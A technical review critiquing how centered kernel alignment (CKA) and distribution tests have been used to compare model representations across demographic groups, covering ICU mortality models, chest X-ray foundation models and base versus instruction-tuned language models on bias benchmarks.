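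Shi and colleagues dispute part of that conclusion. The study took the highest score over all pairs of layers, and the threshold for that maximum tends to depend on the layers with the largest effective dimension. In one family of language models, calibration changed the trend with model size from rising (0.68) to falling (−0.85). When they used a middle layer or the last layer instead, calibration did not change the trend's direction. A fairness study runs a similar risk if it searches every layer and reports the one with the largest gap between groups. To avoid this, the analyst can choose the layer in advance or repeat the whole search in every shuffle.

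Calibration alone doesn't make groups of different sizes comparable. Chance scores vary more in a small group, so a weak but real similarity may fall below the threshold for 20 patients and above it for 1,000. Switching to nearest neighbors doesn't solve the problem either, because two unrelated models share on average k/(n − 1) of each patient's k nearest neighbors. For ten neighbors, that is 0.20 in a group of 50 and 0.01 in a group of 1,000.

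### A procedure for comparing groups

A sound comparison combines several safeguards, because each rules out a different explanation for a gap between two groups' scores.

| Step | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Draw equally many patients from each group | One group is smaller |
| Use debiased CKA | Chance scores are high, or higher for the more varied group |
| Repeat the draws and report intervals | The gap depends on which patients the analyst drew |
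| Train each model from several random seeds | The gap belongs to one training run |
| Shuffle the group labels | Random groups would show an equally large gap |

The smallest group limits how large the subsamples can be. If that group has 50 patients and the analyst draws 50 without replacement, every subsample is the same and the interval has no width. Subsamples of 40 aren't much better, because any two share at least 30 patients and so vary less than fresh samples would.

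The usual alternative is the bootstrap, which draws 50 patients with replacement, so some appear more than once. The similarity between a patient and their duplicate lies off the diagonal, where the debiased estimator doesn't remove it. A sample of n contains n − 1 such entries on average, almost as many as the diagonal. The analyst should exclude these entries too, or use the bootstrap only for the width of the interval and center the interval on the original score.

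Each draw should also sample patients rather than records, because two stays by the same person are not independent evidence. The intensive-care data contain about 21,100 stays from 18,100 patients.

**Training seeds.** More patients can't replace more training runs. Shi and colleagues studied a simple linear network trained to reproduce its inputs. They proved that, under certain conditions, the random starting weights keep CKA between two runs below 1 however much training data the network receives. Penalizing large weights removes this difference in that model. For deep networks, the analyst has to measure how much results vary between runs by computing the gap between groups for every pair of trained models. Five supervised and five self-supervised networks give 25 pairs, but these come from only ten training runs, so they aren't 25 independent results.

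**Shuffled labels.** To test whether a gap between women and men is larger than chance would produce, the analyst shuffles the labels "female" and "male" while keeping each patient's two rows, one from each model, together. Each shuffle produces two random groups of the original sizes, and the analyst repeats the full calculation on them, including any subsampling. Shuffling the pairing of patients between models, as Murphy and colleagues did, tests instead whether the models are similar at all.

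The p-value formula is the same for both. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) used it with 1,000 shuffled pairings to test the similarity between two artificial agents that had developed a shared code. For a gap between groups, it becomes:

p = (1 + number of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible value is about 0.001.

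A difference in death rates alone can produce a gap, so a small p-value doesn't show that the protected attribute is the cause. The analyst can account for this by shuffling labels only among patients with the same outcome. Each shuffled group keeps its real death rate, so the shuffled gaps include any gap the death rates cause. Gröger and colleagues recommend this kind of restricted shuffle whenever the examples fall into clusters.

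A large p-value is weak evidence that the models treat the groups alike, especially when one group is small. With 20 patients, debiased CKA between unrelated models has a standard deviation of 0.08, so a modest real gap could easily go undetected. The interval is more informative in that case because it shows how large a gap is consistent with the data.

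## Observed group differences in health data

In 2024, Yfantidou and colleagues conditioned CKA on protected attributes and found that a supervised and a self-supervised model had more similar representations for some groups of intensive-care patients than for others. Similarity was higher for men than for women, for Hispanic than for Black patients, and for patients who paid for their own care than for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. In each pair, both models also predicted deaths more accurately for the group with higher similarity. The researchers concluded that larger gaps in similarity accompany larger gaps in accuracy. That conclusion is based on four attributes in one dataset, and other explanations could also fit the published numbers.

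### Three datasets and one small network

The workshop paper covered only the MIMIC-III intensive-care records. The longer conference paper added a sleep study and a study of data from students' phones and wearables.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | People | Examples | Size of one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Death in hospital | 18,100 | 21,100 | 48 time steps, 76 channels |
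| MESA | Asleep or awake | 1,817 | 2.2 million | 101 time steps, 5 channels |
| GLOBEM | Self-reported depression | 497 | 8,100 | 28 days, 1,390 channels |

The network was the three-layer encoder from the mortality example. For the self-supervised version, the researchers pre-trained it with SimCLR for 200 passes through the data. They then put a small classifier on top and fine-tuned it with labels for 100 passes.

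The researchers varied how much of the pre-trained network they fine-tuned on labeled data. First they froze all three convolutional layers and fine-tuned only the classifier. Then they unfroze the layers one at a time, starting with the last, which usually holds the most task-specific features. They also tried other combinations, such as freezing only the middle layer. This gave six self-supervised versions to compare with the supervised network.

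On MIMIC-III, the version with only the middle layer frozen did best of the six. Its AUC was 0.829, against 0.839 for the supervised network, and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The other five versions scored between 0.596 and 0.745. The version with no frozen layers scored highest of these five, but its gap from the supervised network is surprising because fine-tuning could change all its weights, just as supervised training could. The starting weights or the training settings must therefore have mattered a great deal. Neither paper mentions repeated runs from different random seeds, so it is unclear how much the ranking would change if training were repeated.

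The researchers used the middle-frozen version for all their main comparisons, including on MESA, where it scored 0.811. The version with no frozen layers scored 0.832 there, about the same as the supervised network's 0.830.

### Did self-supervision make the models fairer?

Yfantidou and colleagues measured fairness with five ratios between a disadvantaged and an advantaged group. The ratios compared the rate of positive predictions, the false positive rate, the false negative rate, and the shares of positive and of negative predictions that are wrong. The researchers called each ratio's distance from 1 its parity deviation and counted a deviation below 0.2 as fair.

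The average deviation on MIMIC-III was 0.24 for the supervised model and 0.21 for the self-supervised model. On GLOBEM it fell from 0.23 to 0.17, which the paper describes as a 30 percent gain in fairness. On MESA the researchers found no significant difference, perhaps because telling sleep from waking is easy or because the dataset is more balanced. The workshop paper used only the error rate ratio on MIMIC-III, where the deviation fell from 0.125 to 0.095.

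The gain on MIMIC-III depends on how one summarizes the ratios. An appendix lists 25 ratios for each model, five for each of five attributes. Their simple average deviation is almost the same for both models, at 0.256 for the supervised model and 0.251 for the self-supervised one. The published averages must come from another calculation, which the paper doesn't explain. The self-supervised model has a clearer advantage when one counts ratios outside the fair range, with 6 of 25 compared with 11 for the supervised model.

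The average deviation fell from 0.17 to 0.10 for gender, but rose from 0.06 to 0.08 for ethnicity and from 0.29 to 0.33 for insurance. Ethnicity and insurance have the largest gaps in accuracy.

The gain on GLOBEM is larger but harder to interpret, because neither model predicted depression better than chance. Their AUCs were 0.534 and 0.524, and both confidence intervals include 0.5. Fairer error rates have little value in such a model. Some groups were also tiny. For people who gave their gender as "other", the supervised model's AUC was 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.6.

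In another experiment on MIMIC-III, the researchers limited the labeled data to between 10 and 150 examples per ethnic group. The two models were about equally unfair with 20 examples or fewer. From 40 examples on, the self-supervised model's deviation fell faster.

### Accuracy for each group

On MIMIC-III, accuracy differed widely between groups under both kinds of training. The table gives the AUC of the best- and worst-served groups for each attribute in the CKA analysis.

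| Group | Supervised | Self-supervised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 0.839 | 0.831 | −0.008 |
| Other languages | 0.831 | 0.820 | −0.011 |
| Men | 0.855 | 0.843 | −0.012 |
| Women | 0.821 | 0.812 | −0.009 |
| Hispanic patients | 0.955 | 0.937 | −0.018 |
| Black patients | 0.762 | 0.759 | −0.003 |
| Self-paying patients | 0.983 | 0.944 | −0.039 |
| Medicaid patients | 0.788 | 0.786 | −0.002 |

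Self-supervision narrowed the insurance gap from 0.195 to 0.158 because the model became less accurate for self-paying patients. Accuracy for Medicaid patients did not improve. The ethnicity gap narrowed in the same way, from 0.193 to 0.178, with accuracy for Black patients almost unchanged.

Previous work had already found these differences. *Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022) reran an earlier mortality model on MIMIC-III, tested it on records from another hospital system, and checked its fairness by gender, ethnicity and insurance. Yfantidou and colleagues cite this work for the finding that models make worse predictions for Black and Medicaid patients. They attribute the high accuracy for Hispanic patients to that group's low death rate of 8.1 percent. But a low death rate can't explain high accuracy in general, because self-paying patients had the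 highest AUC and a death rate of 17.0 percent.

### Similarity for each group

The researchers reported conditioned CKA for MIMIC-III only. They compared each of the supervised model's three convolutional layers with each of the self-supervised model's three, which gave a grid of nine scores per group. For each attribute, they made one grid for the group with the best predictions, one for the group with the worst, and one for a random subset with equal numbers from every group. A fourth grid showed the best group's scores minus the worst group's.

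The grids for the balanced subset resembled earlier results on images, in which supervised and self-supervised networks were similar in their first layers and diverged in later ones. Only the fourth grid is relevant to fairness.

| Attribute | Gap in AUC, supervised | Median gap in CKA | Range of the nine gaps in CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.008 | 0.016 | −0.09 to 0.044 |
| Gender | 0.034 | 0.12 | 0.035 to 0.24 |
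| Ethnicity | 0.193 | 0.14 | −0.066 to 0.45 |
| Insurance | 0.195 | 0.22 | 0.086 to 0.51 |

The AUC gaps round to 0, 3, 19 and 19 points, and the median CKA gaps rise in the same order. At the center of each grid, which compares the two second layers, the gaps follow the same trend, at 0.04, 0.12, 0.36 and 0.38. This comparison is interesting because the self-supervised model's second layer was the frozen one, so labels never changed its weights directly.

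The gaps for ethnicity and insurance were mostly larger in comparisons with the self-supervised model's second and third layers, while the gaps for gender were largest in comparisons with its first layer. An explanation that attributes all the gaps to one process would have to account for this difference.

### Where "13 times" comes from

According to the conference paper's abstract, differences in representation between the best- and worst-served groups were up to 13 times greater for attributes with larger performance gaps. This figure comes from dividing the median CKA gap for insurance (0.22) by the one for language (0.016), which gives 13.75.

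Both 0.22 and 0.016 are medians of the best-minus-worst grids, so the abstract's wording is correct. The results section of the published version incorrectly labels them as median CKA and reports that similarity for the best-served group is up to 13 times greater for insurance than for language. A CKA of 0.016 for English speakers would mean that the two models had almost nothing in common, but the paper reports that their early layers were similar. A reader who starts with the results section could easily conclude that the models were 13 times more alike for self-paying patients than for English speakers.

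Even as a ratio of gaps, the figure is unstable because its denominator is so close to zero. Three of the nine language gaps are negative, and the average of all nine is practically zero, so a ratio of averages would have no useful meaning. The ratio of the average absolute gaps is about 7.5, or 9.5 for the second layers alone. The difference between the two medians, 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, describes the result better.

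The language comparison may also be misleading. The paper reports that 86.6 percent of patients speak English, with death rates of 9.9 percent for English speakers and 17.5 percent for the rest. Those numbers imply an overall death rate of 10.9 percent, but the rates for men and women imply 13.2 percent. The two would agree if English speakers made up about 57 percent of the patients. The likely reason for the mismatch is that "other" includes the many patients whose language the hospital didn't record. If so, the smallest gap in the study is between known English speakers and a mixed group that probably includes many other English speakers.

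### How much the trend can bear

Four attributes are very few for a trend. Ethnicity and insurance have nearly the same performance gap, so the similarity gaps fit the pattern if language has the smallest and gender the second smallest. Two of the 24 possible orders meet this condition, so chance alone would produce the trend one time in 12. The nine cells of each grid don't add independent evidence, because they come from the same patients and the same two networks. If performance is measured by the self-supervised model's accuracy instead of the supervised model's, ethnicity rather than insurance has the largest performance gap, but insurance still has the largest similarity gap.

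The paper leaves age out of the CKA comparison without giving a reason, although it could have been a fifth attribute. The supervised model's performance gap between older and younger patients was 0.04, slightly larger than the gap for gender, so if the trend held, the similarity gap for age would be at least 0.12.

The number and size of the groups could produce much of the trend. Gender and language each have two large groups. Ethnicity and insurance have four or five, some of them small, and the study compared only the best and worst of these. The difference between the extremes tends to grow with the number of groups and shrink as the groups get larger. Yfantidou and colleagues found in their own results that accuracy was close to the overall figure for groups that made up more than 35 percent of a dataset, but differed from it much more for smaller groups.

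Small groups also get inflated CKA scores, which would exaggerate the reported differences here. MIMIC-III has fewer Hispanic than Black patients and far fewer self-paying than Medicaid patients, and in both comparisons the smaller group has the higher score. The paper doesn't state how many patients went into each score, but the confidence intervals allow a rough estimate of the numbers in the test data. The supervised model's AUC for Black patients has an interval from 0.65 to 0.85, about what the standard formula gives for 30 deaths. At a death rate of 9.2 percent, that is roughly 330 patients.

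Suppose the insurance comparison involved 30 self-paying and 250 Medicaid patients, and both layers had an effective dimension of 5. Two unrelated models would then have an average CKA of about 0.17 for the first group and 0.02 for the second, a gap of 0.15 without any real difference in agreement. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that group size could account for much of a median gap of 0.22. Group size doesn't explain the gap between men and women, because men slightly outnumber women in the data, so inflation would lower the men's score relative to the women's.

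A group with more deaths can also get a higher score, as in the earlier calculation for age. This could have contributed to the insurance gap, since 17.0 percent of self-paying patients died, compared with 10.5 percent of Medicaid patients. The other attributes show the opposite pattern. Hispanic patients had higher scores than Black patients but a lower death rate, and men had higher scores than women but a slightly lower death rate.

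The researchers don't state whether they centered each group's data, which could also affect the scores. They compared only one supervised and one self-supervised network, so the gap for gender could be specific to that pair. Training a few more networks from new random starts would show whether it is, and would take little compute because the encoder is small.

### Low agreement doesn't identify the worse model

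The two papers link low similarity to different outcomes. In the workshop paper, the researchers suggest that the lower similarity for women could partly explain why the self-supervised model was fairer. In the conference paper, they suggest that the lower similarity for Black patients could contribute to the models' poor performance on this group.

Accuracy for women fell from 0.821 with the supervised model to 0.812 with the self-supervised model, and it fell about as much for men. This doesn't support the first reading. If the self-supervised model had represented women differently in a way that corrected the supervised model's mistakes, accuracy for women should have improved.

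The two models' AUCs were within 0.003 of each other for Black and Medicaid patients, on whom their representations agreed less, but differed by 0.039 for self-paying patients, on whom they agreed more. The intervals are wide, so this pattern may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that disagreement between the representations affected performance. Two models with the same AUC can still make mistakes on different patients. The researchers could test for this by comparing the two models' predictions patient by patient within each group.

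They offer two possible reasons for the low agreement. The self-supervised model may capture patterns that the supervised one misses, because it relies less on labels. Alternatively, the supervised model may fit the labels closely and generalize poorly to groups with little data. They tested neither idea, but they call it crucial to find out why the models differ on the worst-served groups. They also warn that self-supervision may not remove every disparity, and that when unfairness comes from small samples, the remedy is to collect more data. The workshop paper called for replication on tasks outside critical care. The conference paper extended the fairness measures, but not the CKA comparison, to two such tasks.

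### Distances between groups

An appendix to the conference paper also compares groups by the distances between their medoids. A group's medoid is the patient whose representation is most typical of the group. The average distance was 4.32 in the supervised model and 7.34 in the self-supervised one, about 70 percent larger. The self-supervised model therefore seems to have separated demographic groups more, although the researchers had expected it to be less biased.

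The comparison isn't conclusive, because distances also grow if a network's activations are larger overall. A second result avoids this problem by comparing distances within one network. In the self-supervised model, but not the supervised one, Medicaid patients were closer to one another than to self-paying patients. The researchers take this as a sign that the self-supervised model's decisions depend partly on features specific to protected groups. Conditioned CKA could not have revealed this, because it never compares patients from different groups.

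### Testing whether features are distributed differently

In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) mainly studied the distance between groups in a foundation model, a large pre-trained network that other developers can adapt to their own tasks. Its developers had trained it on ordinary photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. The second stage used disease labels extracted from radiology reports, so the model was not strictly self-supervised.

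The researchers compared it with a standard image network trained to detect diseases in CheXpert, a public collection of X-rays. Their sample had 127,118 images from 42,884 patients, with 38,240 images set aside for testing. The analysis had four steps:

1. Run the test images through each network and record the features, which are the activations that a disease classifier would receive.
2. Resample the test set so that the racial groups have equal numbers and similar ages and rates of disease.
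3. Find the principal components of the features.
4. For each component, test whether two groups' values could come from the same distribution.

For the last step, they used the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F₁(x) be the share of the first group with a value of at most x, and F₂(x) the same share for the second group. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two curves:

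D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

D is 0 if the two groups' values have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The statistic uses the whole curve, so it responds to differences in spread and shape as well as in the average.

The first three components mainly separated healthy patients from sick ones. On each component, the researchers compared men with women and compared the three racial groups (Asian, Black and White) in pairs, making 12 comparisons per model. After correction for multiple testing, 10 of the 12 were significant in the foundation model and 4 in the standard network. All three comparisons by sex were significant in the foundation model, and none were in the standard network. Some patients had several X-rays, so the researchers repeated the analysis with one image per patient and reached the same conclusions.

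The researchers then checked whether these differences came with unequal performance. They trained three classifiers of increasing complexity on the foundation model's features and measured performance as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, at a threshold that gave an overall false positive rate of 20 percent. Compared with each classifier's average over all groups, performance was 6.8 to 7.8 percent lower for women at recognizing X-rays with no abnormality, and 10.7 to 11.6 percent lower for Black patients at detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The standard network had smaller disparities and better overall performance.

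This evidence is stronger than the CKA trend in two respects. Glocker and colleagues corrected for age and disease before comparing groups, and they measured performance with classifiers that used the same features they had tested. The link to performance is still an association, based on comparing two networks that differ in many ways. The standard network was trained on CheXpert itself, while the researchers couldn't fine-tune the foundation model because it was available only through an interface that returned finished features. They acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference in performance. They also couldn't trace the origin of the bias because they knew too little about the training data.

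A statistically significant difference can also be small. With 1,000 patients in each group, a difference of about 6 percentage points between the two curves is enough to give a p-value below 0.05 before correction. A count such as 10 of 12 indicates that differences exist, but the performance results are needed to judge whether they are large enough to matter.

### What each method can detect

Distribution tests and conditioned CKA respond to almost entirely different things.

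| Difference | Conditioned CKA between two models | Distribution test on one model |
|---|---|---|
| One group's average lies elsewhere | Not detected, because centering removes it | Detected |
| One group is more spread out in every direction | Not detected, because the score ignores scale | Detected |
| Two models arrange the members of one group differently | Detected | Not detected |

The first row matters most for fairness, as a short calculation from a later paper makes clear. Cheong, Mogharabin and colleagues (2026), in *FairSSL*, consider a classifier that gives each patient the score w · z, where z is the patient's representation and w is a list of weights. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average representations of two groups, the difference between their average scores is:

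w · (μ₁ − μ₀)

This difference depends only on the distance between the groups' averages along the direction the classifier uses, which conditioned CKA ignores.

A distribution test also needs only one model and doesn't require pairing patients. A hospital could apply it to a purchased model without training a second one.

The tests examine one component at a time, so they can miss differences in how components combine. Suppose the women's values on two components are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while the men's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each component has the same distribution in both groups, so the tests would find no difference, although a classifier that multiplied the two values could separate the sexes perfectly. Like linear CKA, an analysis of the first few components also mainly reflects the directions with the most variance. In the chest X-ray study, the first three components explained more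 than 53 percent of the variance in the standard network but only 37 percent in the foundation model, so testing those three leaves most of the variance in the foundation model's features untested.

### What later studies measured

Glocker and colleagues could not test a fully self-supervised X-ray model because none was publicly available. They expected such a model to have similar biases, because self-supervised training groups images that look alike and networks can recognize sex and race from X-rays with high accuracy. The larger distances between groups in the self-supervised mortality model fit this expectation, though they come from a different kind of data.

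Researchers have since focused on changing self-supervised training rather than repeating the CKA comparison. *FairSimCLR*, for instance, adds a penalty for disparities between groups to SimCLR and applies it to images of skin conditions.

Cheong and colleagues, also using MIMIC-III, compared the SimCLR method of Yfantidou and colleagues with six other existing self-supervised methods. They reduced the representations to two principal components and measured the distance between the averages for men and women, rather than using CKA. They also combined four fairness ratios into one score, with 1 as parity. SimCLR was the fairest of the seven with 0.94, while the others ranged from 0.41 to 0.88. Fairness therefore depended heavily on the method, so a result for SimCLR doesn't apply to self-supervision in general.

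The high score is little evidence of SimCLR's usefulness, because its predictions were poor. It classified 74 percent of patients correctly, whereas predicting survival for everyone in the test set would have been right about 88 percent of the time. The study also included no supervised model on MIMIC-III, so it doesn't test the original claim that self-supervision is fairer there.

Cheong and colleagues compared the fairness of supervised and self-supervised training on D-Vlog, a collection of video diaries by people with and without signs of depression. Six of the seven supervised methods had a fairness score of 0.62 or higher, while none of the seven existing self-supervised methods scored above 0.52. On recordings of brain activity and speech from 53 people, the scores for the two kinds of training overlapped widely. The researchers concluded that self-supervised training on several types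 of data does not necessarily make a model fairer than supervised training.

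## Comparing models on prompts and images that carry social bias

In the health studies, each example was a person, and researchers compared two models on one group at a time. Other researchers compare models on all the examples together, using prompts about social groups or images from a dataset in which a group characteristic largely predicts the label. A high CKA then means, for instance, that two models represent questions about gender in similar ways. It doesn't show whether their representations are as similar for questions about women as for questions about men.

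*Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compares 30 language models on prompts that carry social bias. One of its main sources is BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one of the paper's examples, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the model must choose which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't include this information, so the right answer is "unknown". Other BBQ questions add a fact that determines the answer.

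This prompt mentions both an older and a younger person, so an analyst can't assign it to either group. A CKA score for "gender" on BBQ likewise covers all the gender questions at once.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

A base model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then usually train it to follow instructions and behave well in conversation, which is called instruction tuning. Jeong and colleagues asked whether this tuning changes how a model represents questions about social groups or only how it answers them. They published average CKA scores between each of five base models and its tuned version on questions about gender, race, religion and nationality.

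For each pair, they compared every layer of the base model with every layer of the tuned one. The same-layer average includes only layers at matching positions, while the all-layer average includes all combinations of layers. The last column below shows how often the base model picked a person on an ambiguous question and the tuned model switched to "unknown", averaged over the four attributes.

| Model | Same-layer CKA | All-layer CKA | Answers switched to "unknown" |
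|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.991 | 0.902 | 9% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.981 | 0.896 | 24% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.973 | 0.851 | 39% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.972 | 0.911 | 49% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.941 | 0.906 | 64% |

The percentages are shares of all ambiguous questions. The paper's formula instead divides by the number of questions on which the base model picked a person, which would give much higher rates. For Gemma 2 9B on gender, the rate would be about 99 percent instead of 73.

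The all-layer average provides little information about tuning. Comparing a base model with itself would give a same-layer average of exactly 1 but a lower all-layer average, because a network's early and late layers differ. LLaMA 3 8B may therefore have the lowest all-layer average because its layers differ more from one another, not because tuning changed it most. A grid comparing the base model's layers with one another would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

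The same-layer average can hide large changes in a few layers. Jeong and colleagues found that later layers drifted more than early and middle ones, especially in the Gemma models. If 28 layers of a 32-layer model were unchanged and the last four each had a CKA of 0.78, the average would still be about 0.973. The last layers are closest to the output, so a change there could matter more for the answer than the average suggests.

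### Scores for each attribute

The next table gives the same-layer average followed by the all-layer average for each set of questions.

| Model | Gender | Race | Religion | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.991 / 0.913 | 0.990 / 0.885 | 0.992 / 0.900 | 0.993 / 0.911 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.983 / 0.920 | 0.970 / 0.859 | 0.983 / 0.890 | 0.987 / 0.916 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.974 / 0.877 | 0.971 / 0.812 | 0.974 / 0.845 | 0.972 / 0.868 |
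| Gemma 3 12B | 0.983 / 0.935 | 0.946 / 0.853 | 0.977 / 0.920 | 0.983 / 0.935 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.936 / 0.903 | 0.942 / 0.899 | 0.944 / 0.905 | 0.943 / 0.918 |

Race has the lowest all-layer average in all five models and the lowest same-layer average in four. Tuning may have changed the representation of race questions most, but the lower averages could also come from the questions themselves. The four sets differ in wording and number, and almost any change of examples changes the CKA between two models. The gaps are also small. The largest same-layer gap within a model is 0.037, between gender and race in Gemma 3 12B.

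The paper also doesn't report how many prompts went into each score or which activations the researchers used. A language model produces a separate list of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word), so an analyst has to decide what counts as one row. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* used only the last token of each prompt. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which compared language models on sequences from formal grammars, gave every token its own row. On BBQ, giving every token a row would fill the table with ordinary words such as "outside" and "the", and the score would depend little on the activations at the moment when the model chooses an answer.

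### How much the answers changed

Jeong and colleagues measured the direction of bias with a score from −100 to 100. They take the answers that name a person and calculate the share that fit the stereotype:

lean = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers other than "unknown") − 1

For ambiguous questions, the score is the lean multiplied by the share of questions the model got wrong by naming someone. Both scores are then multiplied by 100. Zero means no lean in either direction, and a model that always answers "unknown" to ambiguous questions also scores zero on them.

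LLaMA 3.1 8B improved the most. Tuning reduced its average score from 18.59 to 1.38 on ambiguous questions and from 31.37 to 4.78 on questions with a definite answer. However, the CKA tables leave out this model. The paper reports only that its middle layers stayed nearly identical, so there is no average CKA value to compare with its change in behavior.

Some small models became more biased. LLaMA 3.2 3B's ambiguous score rose from 11.95 to 15.71, although tuning switched about half of its answers to "unknown". On gender questions, it lost 758 answers that went against the stereotype and 685 that fit it, so a larger share of the remaining answers fit the stereotype.

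The bias scores don't always match the paper's counts of switched answers, so they should be read with some caution. For LLaMA 3 8B on ambiguous gender questions, the base model's score is −11.45, indicating a lean against stereotypes. But the counts imply that it gave about 950 stereotyped answers and 730 that went against the stereotype. The two calculations may label answers differently.

### Suppressed or removed?

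Because tuning changed the answers a lot while CKA stayed high, Jeong and colleagues conclude that it leaves the underlying representations largely intact, "suggesting that stereotypical associations are suppressed rather than removed." If so, an unusual prompt could bring the stereotypes back.

A high CKA is not enough to support this conclusion. Suppose a base model's representations of the prompts vary equally along eleven directions, one of which determines whether the model gives a stereotyped answer. If tuning erased only that direction, CKA would be √(10/11), or about 0.95, which is higher than the 0.941 for Gemma 2 9B. If that direction had a tenth as much variance as each of the others, erasing it would leave CKA at 0.9995. The published scores are therefore compatible with both suppression and removal.

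BBQ's format probably raises the scores further, because many of its prompts come from the same templates with different people filled in. Two prompts from one template share most of their words, so nearly any model will give them similar activations. Suppose ten directions of equal variance separate the templates, and ten others, each with a fifth as much variance, separate the prompts within a template. Two models whose representations matched completely between templates and not at all within them would still have a CKA of 0.96. The differences within a template are the relevant ones here because they include who plays which role. An analyst could isolate them by subtracting each template's average activations before computing CKA.

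The first table also offers some evidence that tuning changed more than the answers. The more answers a model switched after tuning, the lower its same-layer CKA with its base version. LLaMA 2 7B switched the fewest answers and has the highest similarity, while Gemma 2 9B switched the most and has the lowest. Five models would line up this way by chance one time in 120. But LLaMA 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B are almost tied on CKA, and nobody planned this comparison in advance. Heavier tuning might also change a model's representations of all prompts, including those unrelated to social groups.

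Better evidence for suppression comes from UnQover, a benchmark with two possible answers and no "unknown" option. Jeong and colleagues found that stereotyped preferences reappeared when tuned models had to choose, and they name LLaMA 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B as clear cases. These are awkward examples because both models still leaned toward stereotypes on BBQ after tuning. GPT-4o mini fits the argument better, since its BBQ score is close to zero but it favored women in its UnQover answers. However, the study doesn't include a base version of GPT-4o mini, so its results can't show what tuning did. UnQover's questions also differ from BBQ's, which could account for some of the change.

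LLaMA 3.1 8B fits the argument least well. After tuning, its bias toward stereotypes on questions with a definite answer fell by 85 percent. If tuning had only taught it to answer "unknown" more often, regardless of the stereotype, its remaining answers would have been as biased as before. Jeong and colleagues describe the change as rebalancing rather than refusal, but selective refusals could also produce it if the model withheld mostly stereotyped answers.

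A more direct test would be to train a probe on the base model's activations to predict whether that model will give a stereotyped answer, then apply the same probe to the tuned model. If the probe could still predict the base model's answers from the tuned model's activations, the tuned model would still contain the information. The researchers could then strengthen or weaken the direction the probe uses and check whether stereotyped answers return.

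### The missing baseline of neutral prompts

Jeong and colleagues didn't report CKA on prompts unrelated to social groups. Without that baseline, a score of 0.97 on gender questions can't show whether tuning affects those questions differently from others.

A suitable baseline would keep BBQ's format and replace the social groups with an irrelevant distinction. The grandson and grandfather could become two passengers, one with a blue bag and one with a green bag. The researchers would then compute CKA between the base and tuned models on the same number of prompts of each kind.

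| CKA on neutral prompts | CKA on gender prompts | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.97 | Tuning changed both kinds of prompt about equally |
| 0.999 | 0.97 | Tuning changed gender prompts more |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | Tuning changed gender prompts less |

These scores are invented, but they show that the same 0.97 can support opposite conclusions. In the second case, tuning would have affected the representation of gender in particular, nearly the reverse of the published interpretation. Only the third case would suggest that tuning had spared the questions about gender. Even then, the calculation with eleven directions would apply, so the baseline could not show whether a stereotype remained.

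The researchers would also need to know how much CKA varies between ordinary tuning runs. If they tuned the same base model twice on different harmless instructions and CKA between the two tuned models was 0.97, a similar score between base and tuned models would be unremarkable. They acknowledge, among other limits, that all their prompts are in English and that they didn't test deliberately debiased models. The five pairs date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer tuning methods may change representations to a different degree.

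### Prompts that differ only in gender or dialect

The same problem affects studies that edit one detail of a prompt. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that changing a patient's gender in a medical question isn't informative by itself, because language models also change their answers after harmless edits. It recommends testing whether answers diverge more after the gender edit than after harmless ones.

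The paper studied outputs, but an analyst could apply its method to CKA by writing three versions of every prompt: the original, one with the gender changed, and one with a harmless change of about the same size. If the gender-swapped and harmlessly edited prompts both have a CKA of 0.98 with the original, the scores provide no evidence that changing the gender affects the representations more than changing the wording.

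*GKnow* (2026) builds such pairs by replacing the subject of a prompt with a counterpart of the opposite gender, such as "sister" for "brother". In some sets, it also picks words that split into the same number of tokens, so that the analyst can compare the two prompts position by position.

*GKnow* used its pairs for activation patching rather than CKA. In this method, researchers run a model on one prompt, replace some of its activations with those from the paired prompt, and measure how much the output changes. Patching can therefore test whether a difference between two representations affects the output, which CKA can't do.

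*It's How You Ask* (2026) applied patching to 1,034 pairs of prompts that made the same request in language associated with women or with men. Across 28 layers, the largest effects were in layers 0, 3, 4, 6 and 7, and the paper concludes that the effect of gendered language arises in early layers. But if the researchers replaced the activations of every token, patching an early layer would be almost the same as running the other prompt, so a large effect there would be expected. The effects of the top five layers are nearly equal, between 6.40 and 6.57 on the paper's measure of change in the output. Comparing them with the effects of patching in a neutral rewording would show how much of the change comes from gendered language.

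A CKA study of dialects could pair sentences with the same meaning, as studies of different languages do. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) computed CKA between African languages with a debiased estimator. It tested how well CKA and four other measures predicted a model's performance in one language after training on a task in another. A dialect study could also usefully check CKA against performance, since a high score between two dialects would matter more if it predicted that a model made similar numbers of errors in both. The paper also warns that earlier work has questioned whether CKA's assumptions hold between languages. Dialects raise a similar difficulty because a translator may change a sentence's tone or formality along with its dialect.

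### An early study of biased images

In *Interpreting Bias in the Neural Networks*, Bangaru, Baru and Chakravarthula (2022) had already used CKA on socially biased data, with images instead of prompts. They trained an 18-layer image network on three datasets, each with a built-in shortcut. The first had handwritten digits whose color usually matched the digit, and the second had small photographs with different kinds of corruption. The third had faces to classify as young or old, and most of the young faces were women's while most of the old ones were men's. In the versions they used, about 5 percent of training images broke the pattern.

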